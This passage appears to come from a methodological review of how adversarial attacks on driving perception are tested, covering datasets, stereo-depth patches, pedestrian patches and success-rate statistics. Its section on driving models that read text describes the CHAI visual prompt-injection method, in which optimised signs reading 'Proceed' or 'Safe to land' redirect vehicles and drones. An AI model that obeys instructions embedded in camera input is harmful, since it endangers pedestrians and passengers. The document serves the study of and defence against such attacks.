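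| Dataset | Size | Cameras | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 5,000 finely and 20,000 coarsely labelled images from 50 cities | Front stereo pair, 2,048 × 1,024 pixels | A class for every pixel |
| KITTI | 7,481 training and 7,518 test images for object detection, with smaller sets for stereo depth | Front stereo pairs, about 1,240 × 375 pixels | 2D and 3D boxes, lidar distances |
| BDD (BDD100K) | 100,000 clips of about 40 seconds | One front camera, 1,280 × 720 pixels | Boxes, lane markings and drivable area on one frame per clip; object tracks in 2,000 clips |
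| nuScenes | 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds | Six cameras around the car, 1,600 × 900 pixels | 3D boxes twice a second, lidar and radar data |
| TuSimple | 6,408 one-second highway clips | One front camera, 1,280 × 720 pixels | Lane markings on the last frame |
| CULane | 133,235 frames from Beijing | One front camera, 1,640 × 590 pixels | Lane markings |
| comma2k19 | 2,019 one-minute segments of a Californian highway | One front camera | The car's position, speed and steering angle |
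| Udacity | 33,805 training and 5,614 test frames | One front camera | Steering angle |
| WoodScape | Over 10,000 images | Four fisheye cameras around the car | Labels for nine tasks, including pixel classes and boxes |
| DriveLM-nuScenes | 4,072 training and 799 validation frames | The six nuScenes cameras | Questions and answers about the scene |

A dataset's frame count can overstate its variety, as with GTSRB's 30 images per sign. nuScenes has about 40,000 labelled moments, but they come from 1,000 scenes, and a car at 50 km/h moves only seven metres between consecutive labelled moments. A tester should not split a scene between the images used to compute a patch and those used to test it, because near-copies would then appear in both sets. Near-copies are much rarer among BDD's images with detection labels, since only one frame per clip has them.

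### Segmentation, tracking and 3D detection

Cityscapes is the standard choice for segmentation. Its test labels are private, so researchers usually measure attacks on the 500 validation images. The usual score is mean intersection over union (IoU), which is computed from the pixels for each class and then averaged over the classes.

An attack can lower that score without doing anything dangerous. A patch of 400 × 200 pixels covers 3.8% of a Cityscapes image, so a model that mislabels only the patch can get up to 3.8% of the pixels wrong while still labelling the road and the pedestrians correctly. The tester should leave the patch's own pixels out of the score and report how many pixels change elsewhere. This should be reported separately for classes such as road and person, because the average over all classes can hide the loss of a single pedestrian.

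Tracking needs consecutive frames in which each object keeps the same identity label, so only the 2,000 tracking clips in BDD are suitable. Single frames can't show whether a hiding attack defeats a tracker. Suppose an attack hides a car from the detector in 15 of 30 frames, a single-frame success rate of 50%, and the tracker keeps an object for five frames after the detector loses it. The tracker never drops the car if the attack hides it in every other frame, but loses it for ten frames if the 15 hidden frames are consecutive. A tester should therefore also report the longest unbroken run of missed frames, or run a tracker on the detector's output.

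For 3D detection, a model combines images from several cameras to estimate each object's position. nuScenes suits this task because it supplies the position and angle of all six cameras. An object at the border between two views appears in both, so an altered surface must look right in both images. A scratched lens, by contrast, changes only one of the six images.

The official nuScenes score counts a detection as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of the real object's centre, and averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The same percentage error in distance can therefore lower the score less for a nearby object than for a distant one. The lens scratch made vehicles seem up to 32% closer. At that maximum, a car 10 metres away appears 3.2 metres closer, which still counts as correct at the 4-metre limit, while a car 50 metres away appears 16 metres closer and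 fails at every limit. A tester who cares about braking should report the error in metres for each range of distances, because the nearer car leaves less room for a mistake.

### Distance from two cameras

A stereo camera consists of two cameras mounted side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them. If d is this shift in pixels, f the focal length in pixels and B the distance between the cameras, the distance to the point is

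$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

For each pixel x, the software chooses the shift with the lowest matching cost C, a measure of how different the two image regions look. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains why repeated patterns cause trouble here. If a pattern repeats every s pixels, then

$$C(x,d) \approx C(x,d+ns)$$

for every whole number n, so several shifts match about equally well.

The size of the resulting error depends on the camera. Stripes that repeat every p metres on a flat surface facing the camera appear fp/Z pixels apart. If the software matches a stripe with its neighbour, the computed distance becomes

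$$Z' = Z\,\frac{B}{B \pm p}$$

If two stereo cameras are 30 cm apart and a surface 10 metres away has a stripe every 6 cm, matching a stripe to its neighbour gives a distance of 8.3 or 12.5 metres. KITTI's cameras are about 54 cm apart, so the same error would give 9 or 11.25 metres. A result measured on KITTI therefore doesn't apply directly to a car whose cameras are closer together.

The software does not always make this mistake. In a *DepthVanish* test, the model placed a patch that only repeated a pattern at 7.1 metres, when the true distance was 7 metres. The edges of the patch have only one good match, which probably helps the model find the right shift. The paper then optimises the intervals between the repeated parts.

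The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a stronger effect. Sara Rampazzi's team, working with two Japanese universities, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors and in both conventional algorithms and neural networks, and reports that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough to cause the error. Ordinary fences can have a similar effect without an attacker. The team tested in simulation and with a real vehicle at a controlled facility, and is due to present the study in November 2026.

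The university's account gives no success rate, error in metres or model names. It therefore supports the claim that repeated patterns can mislead real stereo systems, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do. It may still be consistent with the 7.1-metre figure, since the projected pattern, the position and the models may all differ.

A tester who adds a patch to KITTI must place it in both images of a stereo pair, with the shift that matches its distance. A patch pasted at the same coordinates in both images has zero shift, as if it were infinitely far away. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) avoids this by using 3D object detection to place a camouflage texture on the target in both views. It optimises the texture to blend the object into the background, and reports missed obstacles and faulty path planning when the stereo output feeds a full perception system.

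KITTI's lidar provides a depth reference that doesn't depend on the attacked cameras. Researchers who record their own images may not have one. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) used a small ground vehicle with cameras 1.8 metres high and 30 cm apart. The vehicle recorded about 144 image pairs per test as it drove towards two patches and stopped two metres away. It had no lidar, so the researchers computed the reference from the images, using distinctive colours to make matching reliable. For a patch with holes, they ignored the holes when computing the reference, so errors measured near the holes partly reflect that choice.

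Testing a lens-scratch attack on a stereo camera requires a dataset that publishes both images in each stereo pair. In a physical experiment, He and colleagues found that their scratch attack still worked on a stereo camera with one clean view, so a second camera doesn't necessarily protect against a damaged lens. They also tried three countermeasures. Software that removes lens flare reduced the shift in depth, but it can erase real parts of the scene. General image enhancement sometimes made the shift larger, and the attacker could defeat a model trained on attacked images by optimising the scratch again.

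### Lanes and steering angles

TuSimple and CULane label the positions of lane markings. A tester can use them to measure how far an altered road surface moves the detected lane, but not how the car would respond, and lane scores and driving behaviour can differ widely. CULane is the better choice for a claim about ordinary traffic because it includes crowded city streets and night scenes, while TuSimple covers highways.

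comma2k19 has no lane labels, but it records what the car did. A tester can run a complete driver-assistance model on its video and compare the model's output with and without the attack. The recording also shows the car's speed and position in each frame, which a tester needs for making a patch on the road grow correctly as the car approaches.

Udacity's dataset is a common choice for models that compute a steering angle. Deng and colleagues used it for the tests described earlier, in which white-box attacks mostly succeeded and transfer attacks mostly failed. The three models they attacked took images reduced to 128 × 128 pixels. On the test frames, the models had root mean square errors between 0.09 and 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1. A model that always steered straight ahead would have had an error of 0.21.

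The success threshold of 0.3 is about three times the models' usual error, so ordinary inaccuracy alone would rarely produce a difference that large. But the study measured the shift from the model's output on the unaltered image, not from the angle the driver chose. If the model was 0.2 too far to the left and the attack moved its output 0.3 to the right, the attack counted as a success even though the final error was only 0.1.

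The success rates varied widely between attacks, as the table shows. IT-FGSM repeats a targeted form of FGSM several times. Opt uses optimisation to search for a small perturbation, and AdvGAN trains a neural network to generate one. Opt and AdvGAN also have universal versions.

| Steering model | IT-FGSM | Opt | Opt, universal | AdvGAN | AdvGAN, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | 59.2% | 91.2% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
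| Nvidia DAVE-2 | 31.8% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| VGG16 | 16.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 98.0% | 96.3% |

On the Epoch model, the universal version of Opt did better than the per-instance version. That shouldn't happen under equal limits, which suggests that the perturbation sizes differed or the search was incomplete. The study gave the attacks different budgets, setting IT-FGSM's control parameter to 0.01 for five steps while allowing AdvGAN to change values by up to 0.3. The table therefore shows that all three models are vulnerable, but not which method is most efficient.

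The 5,614 test frames are also less independent than they look. If the camera recorded 20 frames per second, they cover less than five minutes of driving. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they used only this dataset and that their findings need checking on others.

### Several tasks in one model

Some perception models share their first layers between tasks to save computing time. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (Ravi Kumar, 2021) describes one, OmniDet, which performs six tasks on images from fisheye cameras, including distance estimation, object detection and finding dirt on the lens. OmniDet covers the area within about ten metres of the car. Ravi Kumar also worked on WoodScape, the dataset made for this kind of model, and helped Ibrahim Sobh's group run white-box and black-box attacks on several tasks at once.

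A perturbation that disturbs the shared layers can damage tasks the attacker didn't target, but it can also leave some of them almost intact. The simulated electromagnetic interference on BDD, for example, severely reduced object detection but had much less effect on drivable-area prediction. WoodScape lets a tester measure such differences on the same images. The tester should report results for every task, including those the attack wasn't designed to affect, because an average across tasks would hide which ones failed.

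Results from WoodScape may not apply to a normal front camera, because its images were taken with fisheye lenses. A fisheye lens bends straight lines, and a square patch changes shape as it moves towards the edge of the image. A patch computed on Cityscapes or BDD would need the same distortion for a fair test on WoodScape.

### Photo collections without driving scenes

MS-COCO includes several classes relevant to driving, such as person, bicycle, car, bus, truck, traffic light and stop sign. Many pretrained detectors use these classes, so a researcher can test a hiding attack on a pedestrian or a stop sign without training a model. However, the stop sign is the only traffic sign in MS-COCO, so the dataset can't be used to test attacks that make a model mistake one sign for another. Its single traffic-light class also doesn't distinguish red from green.

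INRIA Person is a small collection of pedestrian photographs, often used to test patches worn on the body. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a patch called TriPatch on INRIA Person and MS-COCO. The paper names autonomous driving as one of the systems at risk but uses no driving dataset.

TriPatch attacks three stages of a detector together. One loss term lowers the confidence of every box labelled "person", a second moves the boxes away from the real pedestrian, and a third makes the most confident boxes overlap so that non-maximum suppression discards them. The paper describes the attacker as seeing only the detector's final output, but the losses use the boxes and scores of many candidates, and the optimisation needs gradients. The result is therefore effectively white-box when the patch is tested on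 the same detector used to compute it.

Yan and colleagues use a modified mAP that treats the detector's output on the unaltered image as the correct answer, so the score starts at 100%. This means the score ignores any pedestrian the detector missed in the unaltered image, and a lamp post it mistook for a person counts as a real pedestrian. This method isolates the effect of the patch quite well, but it doesn't measure how many real people go undetected.

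In white-box tests, the remaining mAP differed considerably between the two datasets:

| Detector | INRIA | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.89% | 0.59% |
| YOLOv3 | 11.98% | 1.33% |
| YOLOv5 | 6.19% | 3.55% |
| YOLOv9 | 6.95% | 2.52% |
| Faster R-CNN | 28.40% | 8.31% |

The paper tests every combination of eight detectors for computing the patch and eight for testing it. The mAP, which is lower when the attack is stronger, is lower on MS-COCO than on INRIA in 55 of the 64 combinations, including all eight that use the same detector for both. The paper nevertheless claims that the attack is generally more effective on INRIA and attributes this to INRIA's simpler backgrounds.

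The transfer results are also hard to use because the results table and the text disagree about what the columns mean. According to the table's headings, each column is the detector used to compute the patch, but according to the text, the columns are the victims. If the headings were right, a patch computed on YOLOv2 would reduce YOLOv4's mAP on INRIA to 0.08%, compared with 18.87% for a patch computed on YOLOv4 itself. It would be very odd for a transfer attack to beat a white-box attack by so much, so the text is more likely to be correct. In that case, YOLOv2 is an easy victim rather than an exceptionally good surrogate.

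Neither collection shows how the patch would work at driving distances. In the printed tests, volunteers wore a 24 × 24 cm patch and stood 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres from the camera, at three viewing angles, with 20 trials for each combination. These distances make the tests more relevant to an indoor surveillance camera than to a car, which covers 1.5 metres in about a tenth of a second at 50 km/h. With a camera 1,280 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view, the patch would be about 177 pixels wide at 1.5 metres but only 13 at 20 metres, where a driver would still have a chance to brake.

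A photo collection can still be useful for developing a patch, comparing optimisation methods or training a surrogate. Researchers making a claim about vehicles also need to test on driving images such as BDD, where pedestrians appear at realistic sizes, and should separate the results by pedestrian height in pixels.

### Driving models that read text

*DriveLM* (2023) introduced a dataset of questions and answers for training and testing vision-language models. Its two parts are DriveLM-nuScenes, which uses real images, and DriveLM-CARLA, which uses a driving simulator. *SimpleLLM4AD* describes the questions in the nuScenes part. Perception questions cover what is in the scene, prediction questions cover what the objects will do next, and planning questions cover what the car should do. Each important object is labelled with an identifier, the name of the camera that shows it, and its pixel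 coordinates, so a tester can check whether an attack changes an answer about a particular pedestrian.

DriveLM is also the name of a driving agent that answers such a series of questions before choosing an action. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) attacked this agent with misleading signs and reported a success rate of 81.8%. In the paper's main example, a car is waiting while pedestrians cross the street, and a sign with a word such as "Proceed" makes the model tell the car to drive on.

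The attacker can display a sign in front of the car but can't touch the car or edit its images. They don't know the model's weights, architecture or training data. They do know the instructions its developer has given it, and they can query it in advance. They also know the general scene but not the exact image the camera will take, so the sign has to work across several images.

The attack has two stages:

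1. A language model proposes short commands. The attacker adds each one to the images as a high-contrast sign, queries the victim and reports the result to the language model, which then suggests another. This produces a list of up to ten phrases.
2. An optimiser tries combinations of phrase, letter colour and background colour. It keeps the most successful ones and draws the next combinations from similar values.

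Ten phrases and two freely chosen colours give about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ possible signs, far too many to test one by one. When the attacker wanted OpenAI's GPT-4o to proceed, optimising both the phrase and the colours succeeded 84.23% of the time, compared with 66.15% for phrases from the list in plain colours and 58.33% for a random phrase in optimised colours.

#### What counted as success

Burbano and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model gave the action the attacker had chosen. Vision-language models can answer the same question differently each time, so they ran the agent 11 times on every unaltered image and took the most frequent answer as the normal one. They also measured how often the model chose the attacker's action when there was no sign. The 81.8% success rate is for GPT-4o on the images used to design the signs. The rate was almost the same on new images, so the signs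 were not fitted to particular pictures.

| Test | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no attack | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuScenes images | 2.08% | 81.92% | 33.08% | 51.25% |
| Small robot, printed sign on the obstacle | 4.28% | 87.76% | 17.40% | 54.29% |
| Small robot, printed sign beside the obstacle | 4.28% | 92.50% | 17.40% | 42.14% |

With no sign present, InternVL2.5 8B, an open-weights model, still chose the attacker's action in a third of cases on new nuScenes images, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. The paper gives both figures a margin of error of more than 15 points, and the result for GPT-4o is much clearer.

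The number of images is small. The researchers collected "over one hundred images" for three applications, two of which involve drones, and split each application's images into one set for designing the sign and one for testing it. They don't give a separate count for DriveLM. If the images were divided evenly among the applications and sets, each set would have about 17, so one image would account for about six percentage points. They also chose scenes in which a wrong command could cause a collision. This is sensible for finding dangerous failures, but the 81.8% doesn't estimate how often a sign would work at a randomly chosen place in nuScenes.

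The victim models were general-purpose and answered DriveLM's questions without special training for driving. The study does not show whether such training, or training against misleading signs, would help. Both models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about newer ones. A follow-up could use all 799 validation frames of DriveLM-nuScenes, include a model trained on the dataset and report each target action separately.

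The robot test shows that the attack can still work when the sign is printed and photographed with a real camera. A second robot blocked the way, so the correct output was a command for the first to stop. In one answer, GPT-4o's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but still gave the command to proceed because of the sign. The test again measured success by the command the model gave for a photograph.

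### The next frame in a recording

A test on recorded driving is open-loop, meaning the model's output does not affect the next frame. In a closed-loop test, the output moves the vehicle, and the next image shows the scene from its new position.

The fixed path of a recorded drive matters most when testing attacks on steering. If an attack turns a car two degrees off course for one second at 50 km/h, the car ends up about half a metre to the side. Its camera then sees the lane from a different position, and the model may steer back or drift further. The Udacity recording continues along the original path, so it can't show either outcome. Adding up the steering errors from successive frames doesn't show it either, because the model would have seen different images after the first error.

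A recording can also distort the success rate of a hiding attack. Suppose a human driver approaches a stop sign at 50 km/h and brakes evenly over the last 20 metres. At 30 frames per second, the camera records about 86 frames in that stretch. A car that missed the sign and kept its speed would record only about 43. The dataset therefore contains twice as many close views as the attacked car would have had, and a success rate averaged over all frames gives them too much weight. Grouping the frames by distance from the sign reduces this problem, but the recording still can't show whether the car would have stopped in time.

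In one drone experiment, Burbano and colleagues tested their attack on still images and in a closed-loop simulation. On new still images, their signs made GPT-4o choose the unsafe roof for an emergency landing in 71.38% of cases. In the simulation, a sign reading "Safe to land" diverted the drone to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs. The scenes and signs differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of closing the loop. A tester also can't convert one figure into the other, because the first is a share of images and the second is a share of flights.

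## Computing the attack success rate

Suppose a tester runs a detector on 1,000 photographs, each showing one traffic sign. Without a patch, the detector finds and correctly names 800 of the signs. With a patch on every sign, it misses 400 of those 800 but finds 20 of the 200 it had missed. These results give several figures for the effect of the attack.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
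| Miss rate without the patch | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |
| Miss rate with the patch | (400 + 180) / 1,000 | 58% |
| Rise in the miss rate | 58% − 20% | 38 points |
| Success rate over detected signs | 400 / 800 | 50% |
| Fall in the number of detected signs | (800 − 420) / 800 | 47.5% |

The attack success rate (ASR) is 50%, because the patch hid 400 of the 800 signs that the detector found without it. The other 200 signs are excluded because the patch cannot hide a sign that the detector already misses. The 58% miss rate includes 180 of those signs, which the detector missed both with and without the patch. The 38-point rise in the miss rate leaves them out, but it subtracts the 20 signs found only with the patch from the 400 hidden ones, and it divides by all 1,000 signs instead of 800. Dividing by 800 gives 47.5%, which is still too low because it also subtracts those 20 signs.

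Cao and colleagues define the ASR as 1 − TP/TP′, where TP is the number of objects the detector still finds under attack and TP′ is the number of ground-truth objects. The result depends on what counts as ground truth. They use the detector's own output on the unaltered image, which gives an ASR of 50% here. Using human labels instead gives 58%.

The miss rate is the false negative rate (FNR), and it is linked to the ASR by

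$$\mathrm{FNR}_{\text{attack}} = (1-\mathrm{FNR}_{\text{clean}})\cdot \mathrm{ASR} + \mathrm{FNR}_{\text{clean}}\cdot(1-r)$$

where r is the share of previously missed signs that the detector recovers. In the example, 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. A reader can use this equation to check a paper that reports all three rates. With a 10 × 10 inch patch in the version of *REAP* that groups signs by shape and size, the FNR of the detector Faster R-CNN rose from 20.2% to 50.5%, and the ASR was 39.2%. These figures imply that the detector recovered about 5% of the missed signs. The estimate is rough because the published rates are averages over 11 classes.

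The same calculation gives a different result for DINO, another detector in that benchmark, after training on patched images. Its FNR fell from 6.1% to 1.1% when the signs carried patches, so it detected more than 80% of the signs it had missed without them. The ASR of 0.1% does not reflect this improvement. *REAP* suggests that the model overfitted to some of the patches. If so, it may have learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign, and a tester should check whether a patch on a bare wall produces a false detection.

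### Targeted and untargeted success

Let f(x′ᵢ) be the model's label for the altered image i, yᵢ the correct label and y\* the label the attacker wants. The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Over N altered images, the two basic rates are

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{untargeted}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x'_i) \neq y_i], \qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{targeted}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x'_i) = y^*]$$

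*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, defines success for classifiers in the untargeted way, as the share of adversarial examples that the model misclassifies. If the model already mislabels 10% of the unaltered images, an attack that changes nothing has a success rate of 10% by this definition. *REAP* avoids the problem by counting only signs that the detector finds before the attack:

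$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ detected and } x'_i \text{ not detected}]}{\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ detected}]}$$

In this formula, "not detected" includes signs that the detector finds but misclassifies. Suppose 300 of the 400 signs lost in the invented case have no box and 100 have a box with the wrong class, including 60 with the class the attacker wanted. The success rate is then 50% if any error counts, 37.5% if the attacker wants to hide the sign, and 7.5% if the attacker wants the detector to report that one class.

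Published success rates for untargeted and targeted attacks can also differ widely. *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) reports 68.57% untargeted and 45.62% targeted success against the traffic-sign detector NanoDet. The two attacks used different numbers of queries, 36 and 45, so they were separate runs, and the 23-point difference is not the share of signs that received an unintended wrong label.

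A classifier can have a targeted attack success rate of 0% and still mislabel every sign. If the attacker wants "Speed Limit 45" and the classifier labels every altered stop sign "Yield", both the targeted success rate and the accuracy are 0%. Pavlitska and colleagues (2024) give this warning about their own formula. They moved a camera towards printed stop signs and counted how often six classifiers gave the attacker's label. The rate for the unaltered sign was 0%, which shows that the classifiers didn't give that label without an attack, but not that they read the sign as "Stop". They also report that the models trained on GTSRB tended to misclassify even clean images.

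Testers can prevent this confusion by separately reporting the shares of images that receive the correct label, the attacker's label, or any other wrong label. For a detector, they also need to report the share with no detection.

### Confidence and overlap thresholds

Changing a detector's confidence threshold can change both the numerator and the denominator of the success rate. Suppose the confidence for a sign is 0.62 without a patch and 0.41 with one. At a threshold of 0.5, the attack succeeds. At 0.3 it fails, because the detector still reports the sign. At 0.7 the sign isn't an eligible case, because the detector doesn't report it even without the patch.

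*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) shows an altered image in which the detector found no objects at a threshold of 0.50 but still found them at 0.25, though with less accurate boxes. A paper could therefore report the attack on that image as a complete success or a partial failure, depending on the threshold.

The tester should therefore set the threshold before the attack and keep it. *REAP* chooses the value that maximises the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on clean images, and uses the same value for patched ones. Someone who picks the threshold after seeing the attacked results can make the attack look stronger or weaker.

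The overlap threshold decides whether a box counts as finding the object. For example, a pedestrian's labelled box might be 50 pixels wide and 150 high, and under attack the detector might draw a box of the same width around only the upper 67 pixels. The intersection over union (IoU) is then 0.45, so at the usual threshold of 0.5 this counts as a miss. Cao and colleagues argue that this isn't a real success for the attack, because a car would still brake for the smaller box. The same applies if the patch breaks one good box into several poor ones.

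They propose a stricter measure, the practical attack success rate (PASR), which counts an attack as successful only if no box touches the pedestrian. In one test, they used an existing method, T-SEA, to compute a patch on the detector YOLOv2, then used the patch against YOLOv3. The ASR was 52.28% and the PASR was 36.16%.

The drop isn't due only to the stricter overlap rule, because the two measures also count different things. The ASR counts pedestrians, while the PASR counts images in which at least one pedestrian has disappeared. If each of three pedestrians in an image has an independent 20% chance of disappearing, the chance that at least one does is 49%. The PASR can therefore exceed the ASR, as it did when the researchers computed the T-SEA patch on YOLOv3 and tested it on YOLOv4 (35.34% against 30.32%). The stricter rule also has a weakness in crowds, where an attack counts as a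 failure if a neighbour's box touches the missed pedestrian.

*BadDet+* (2026), a study of backdoor attacks, handles both issues. It includes the overlap threshold in the measure's name, as in "ASR@50", and alters only one object at a time, so that a patch on one sign can't affect the result for another.

### What mean average precision adds

Mean average precision (mAP) doesn't depend on one confidence threshold. The tester ranks all boxes by confidence, computes precision P and recall R at every cut-off, and takes the area under the resulting curve for each of the K classes:

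$$\mathrm{AP} = \int_0^1 P(R)\,dR, \qquad \mathrm{mAP} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{AP}_k$$

Deciding which boxes are correct still requires an overlap threshold. *DETOUR* (2026) explains the usual notation, in which mAP@50 uses an IoU of 0.5 and mAP@50:95 covers the range from 0.5 to 0.95.

The mAP also penalises false alarms, which the ASR of a hiding attack ignores. But because it depends on how the boxes rank by confidence and not on the confidence values themselves, it can stay the same when an attack succeeds. Suppose a patch lowers the confidence of every correct box from 0.9 to 0.3, while all false boxes stay below 0.2. The ranking and the mAP don't change, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 no longer reports any objects.

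The choice of measure can change which model looks weaker. On the main version of *REAP*, with 100 sign classes, the 10 × 10 inch patch raised the miss rate (FNR) by 17.9 points for DINO and 11.1 for Faster R-CNN. But DINO's mAP fell by only 7.8 points, while Faster R-CNN's fell by 13.5.

It can also change which attack looks stronger. Cao and colleagues compared T-SEA with their own method, P³A, by computing patches on YOLOv4-tiny and testing them on YOLOv3:

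| Measure | T-SEA | P³A | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP that remains | 35.14% | 40.64% | T-SEA |
| ASR | 55.97% | 55.99% | Practically equal |
| PASR | 47.89% | 56.73% | P³A |

There may be good reasons to report only one of these measures, but readers then can't check how much the ranking depends on that choice. The best practice is to report the ASR at stated confidence and overlap thresholds, together with the mAP on clean and attacked images.

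### Averages over classes, frames and distances

The 39.2% attack success rate for Faster R-CNN is the plain average of 11 class rates, which range from 3.8% for upside-down triangles to 89.1% for small diamonds. Weighting each class by its number of signs in the benchmark lowers the average to about 32%, because circles make up more than half of the signs and have a rate of 26.2%. The plain average is suited to questions about sign types, while the weighted average is suited to questions about a randomly chosen sign. The paper should also report the class rates, since neither average shows how often the attack succeeds on small diamonds.

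Averaging over attacks can hide the worst case. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested defences against many patches on 11 detectors and reported the average precision for detecting people. PAD and NutNet had almost the same mean, 76.12% and 76.53%, but their minimums were 40.99% and 55.79%. An attacker can choose the patch that works best, so the minimum is more informative about security than the mean.

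For a video of an approaching sign, the average success rate depends on which distances the tester includes. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) printed stop signs with earlier hiding attacks and measured the white-box success rate per frame outdoors. The table gives their results for a version of RP2, the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues, and for FTE, an attack from 2022.

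| Distance | RP2 | FTE |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average | 56.8% | 47.5% |

RP2 averages 88.4% over the farther half of the range and 25.2% over the nearer half. A paper could report either figure as "the success rate" by choosing where the video starts and stops. The two attacks also have similar overall averages but fail at different distances. Whether these failures matter depends on how the whole vehicle uses its detections, since a single clear view of the sign may be enough.

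Counting boxes over a whole video can also mislead. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (2025) divides the number of boxes detected under attack by the number detected in the clean video. A ratio of 0 means every box has gone, and a ratio above 1 means the attack has increased the number of boxes. But a ratio of 1 could mean that nothing changed, or that the detector missed ten real objects and reported ten false ones.

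Successive frames of one sign tend to succeed or fail together, like the 30 images of each sign in GTSRB. A standard formula estimates how many independent observations such frames are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here n is the total number of frames, m is the number of frames per sign, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same sign. An approach at 50 km/h gives about 130 frames. If ρ is 0.5, they carry about as much information as two independent observations, and 1,300 frames of ten signs carry about as much as 20. Testing more signs and streets adds information, while raising the frame rate adds almost none, so testers should compute one rate per sign and base the margin of error on the number of signs.

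### Intervals for small samples

Tests with real cars often have only a few runs. Wang and colleagues put printed attacks in front of commercial cars and tested every combination of car, sign and attack three times. In each combination, the attack succeeded either all three times or not at all. They wrote that they couldn't calculate statistical significance for individual combinations because the results had no variance.

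An exact binomial interval works even without variance. For three successes in three runs, the lower limit of the 95% interval is the success probability p at which this result would have a 2.5% chance:

$$p^3 = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.29$$

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 29% to 100%. Similarly, zero successes in three runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 71%.

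| Number of runs | Interval if all succeed | Interval if none succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% to 100% | 0% to 71% |
| 15 | 78% to 100% | 0% to 22% |
| 30 | 88% to 100% | 0% to 12% |
| 72 | 95% to 100% | 0% to 5% |

Suppose a car recognises the normal sign in all three control runs and misses the altered sign in all three attack runs. Even this contrast leaves some doubt, because the confidence intervals for the two failure rates overlap. If the sticker had no effect and three of the six runs failed by chance, the probability that all three failures would fall in the attack runs is 1 in 20. Counting the equally extreme opposite result gives a two-sided p-value of 10%, above the usual 5% threshold.

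These intervals are valid only if the runs are independent, and they apply only to the conditions of the test. Even consistent results from three runs on one sunny afternoon are weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed in rain or on another street.

### Controls

The basic control is to run the model on the same images without the attack. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) reports the accuracy of sign classifiers for different patch sizes, including zero (no patch). The defended model in the table was trained on images with adversarial rectangles.

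| Patch area | Undefended model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.38% | 94.69% |
| 5% | 75.87% | 90.68% |
| 10% | 58.62% | 88.41% |
| 25% | 22.47% | 58.71% |

The defended model mislabels 9.32% of the images with a 5% patch and 5.31% with no patch, so the patch adds about 4 points. A reader who saw only the first figure would attribute more than twice that increase to the patch. If a plot of attack success against patch size or ε starts above zero, it includes clean errors as successes. The clean test has to include the particular signs used in the attack, since a model with high average accuracy may still misread some of them.

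A patch can cause errors through its pattern or by covering part of the sign. To separate these effects, the tester repeats the test with a plain or random patch of the same size in the same position. Without this control, errors caused by covering the sign can be wrongly attributed to a large patch's pattern. *REAP* includes an extreme case, a 50 × 50 inch patch that covers every sign completely. It succeeded on at least 99.7% of signs with all three undefended detectors, but a blank board would probably do about as well. When covering the sign causes the errors, patches with unrelated patterns or patches computed for other models typically all work about equally well.

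Suppose a grey square hides 240 of the 800 detected signs, and the optimised patch hides the same 240 plus 160 more. The patch's total effect is 50%, since it hides 400 of the 800 signs. The effect of the optimisation is 29%, since the patch hides 160 of the 560 signs that are still detected with the grey square.

A universal or per-class patch also needs test images separate from those the attacker used to make it. Reusing the attacker's images will probably make the success rate too high. *REAP* sets aside 5 images per class for the attacker in its main version and 50 in the simpler one. A paper that reports the success rate on both the attacker's images and new ones is easier to trust, because readers can see whether the rate drops.

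Using the test images to choose the best of several patches causes a milder version of the same error. Suppose a tester computes 20 patches that all have a true success rate of 50% and tries each on its own sample of 100 signs. The highest score will average about 59% by luck alone. The tester should choose the patch on one set of images and measure its success on another.

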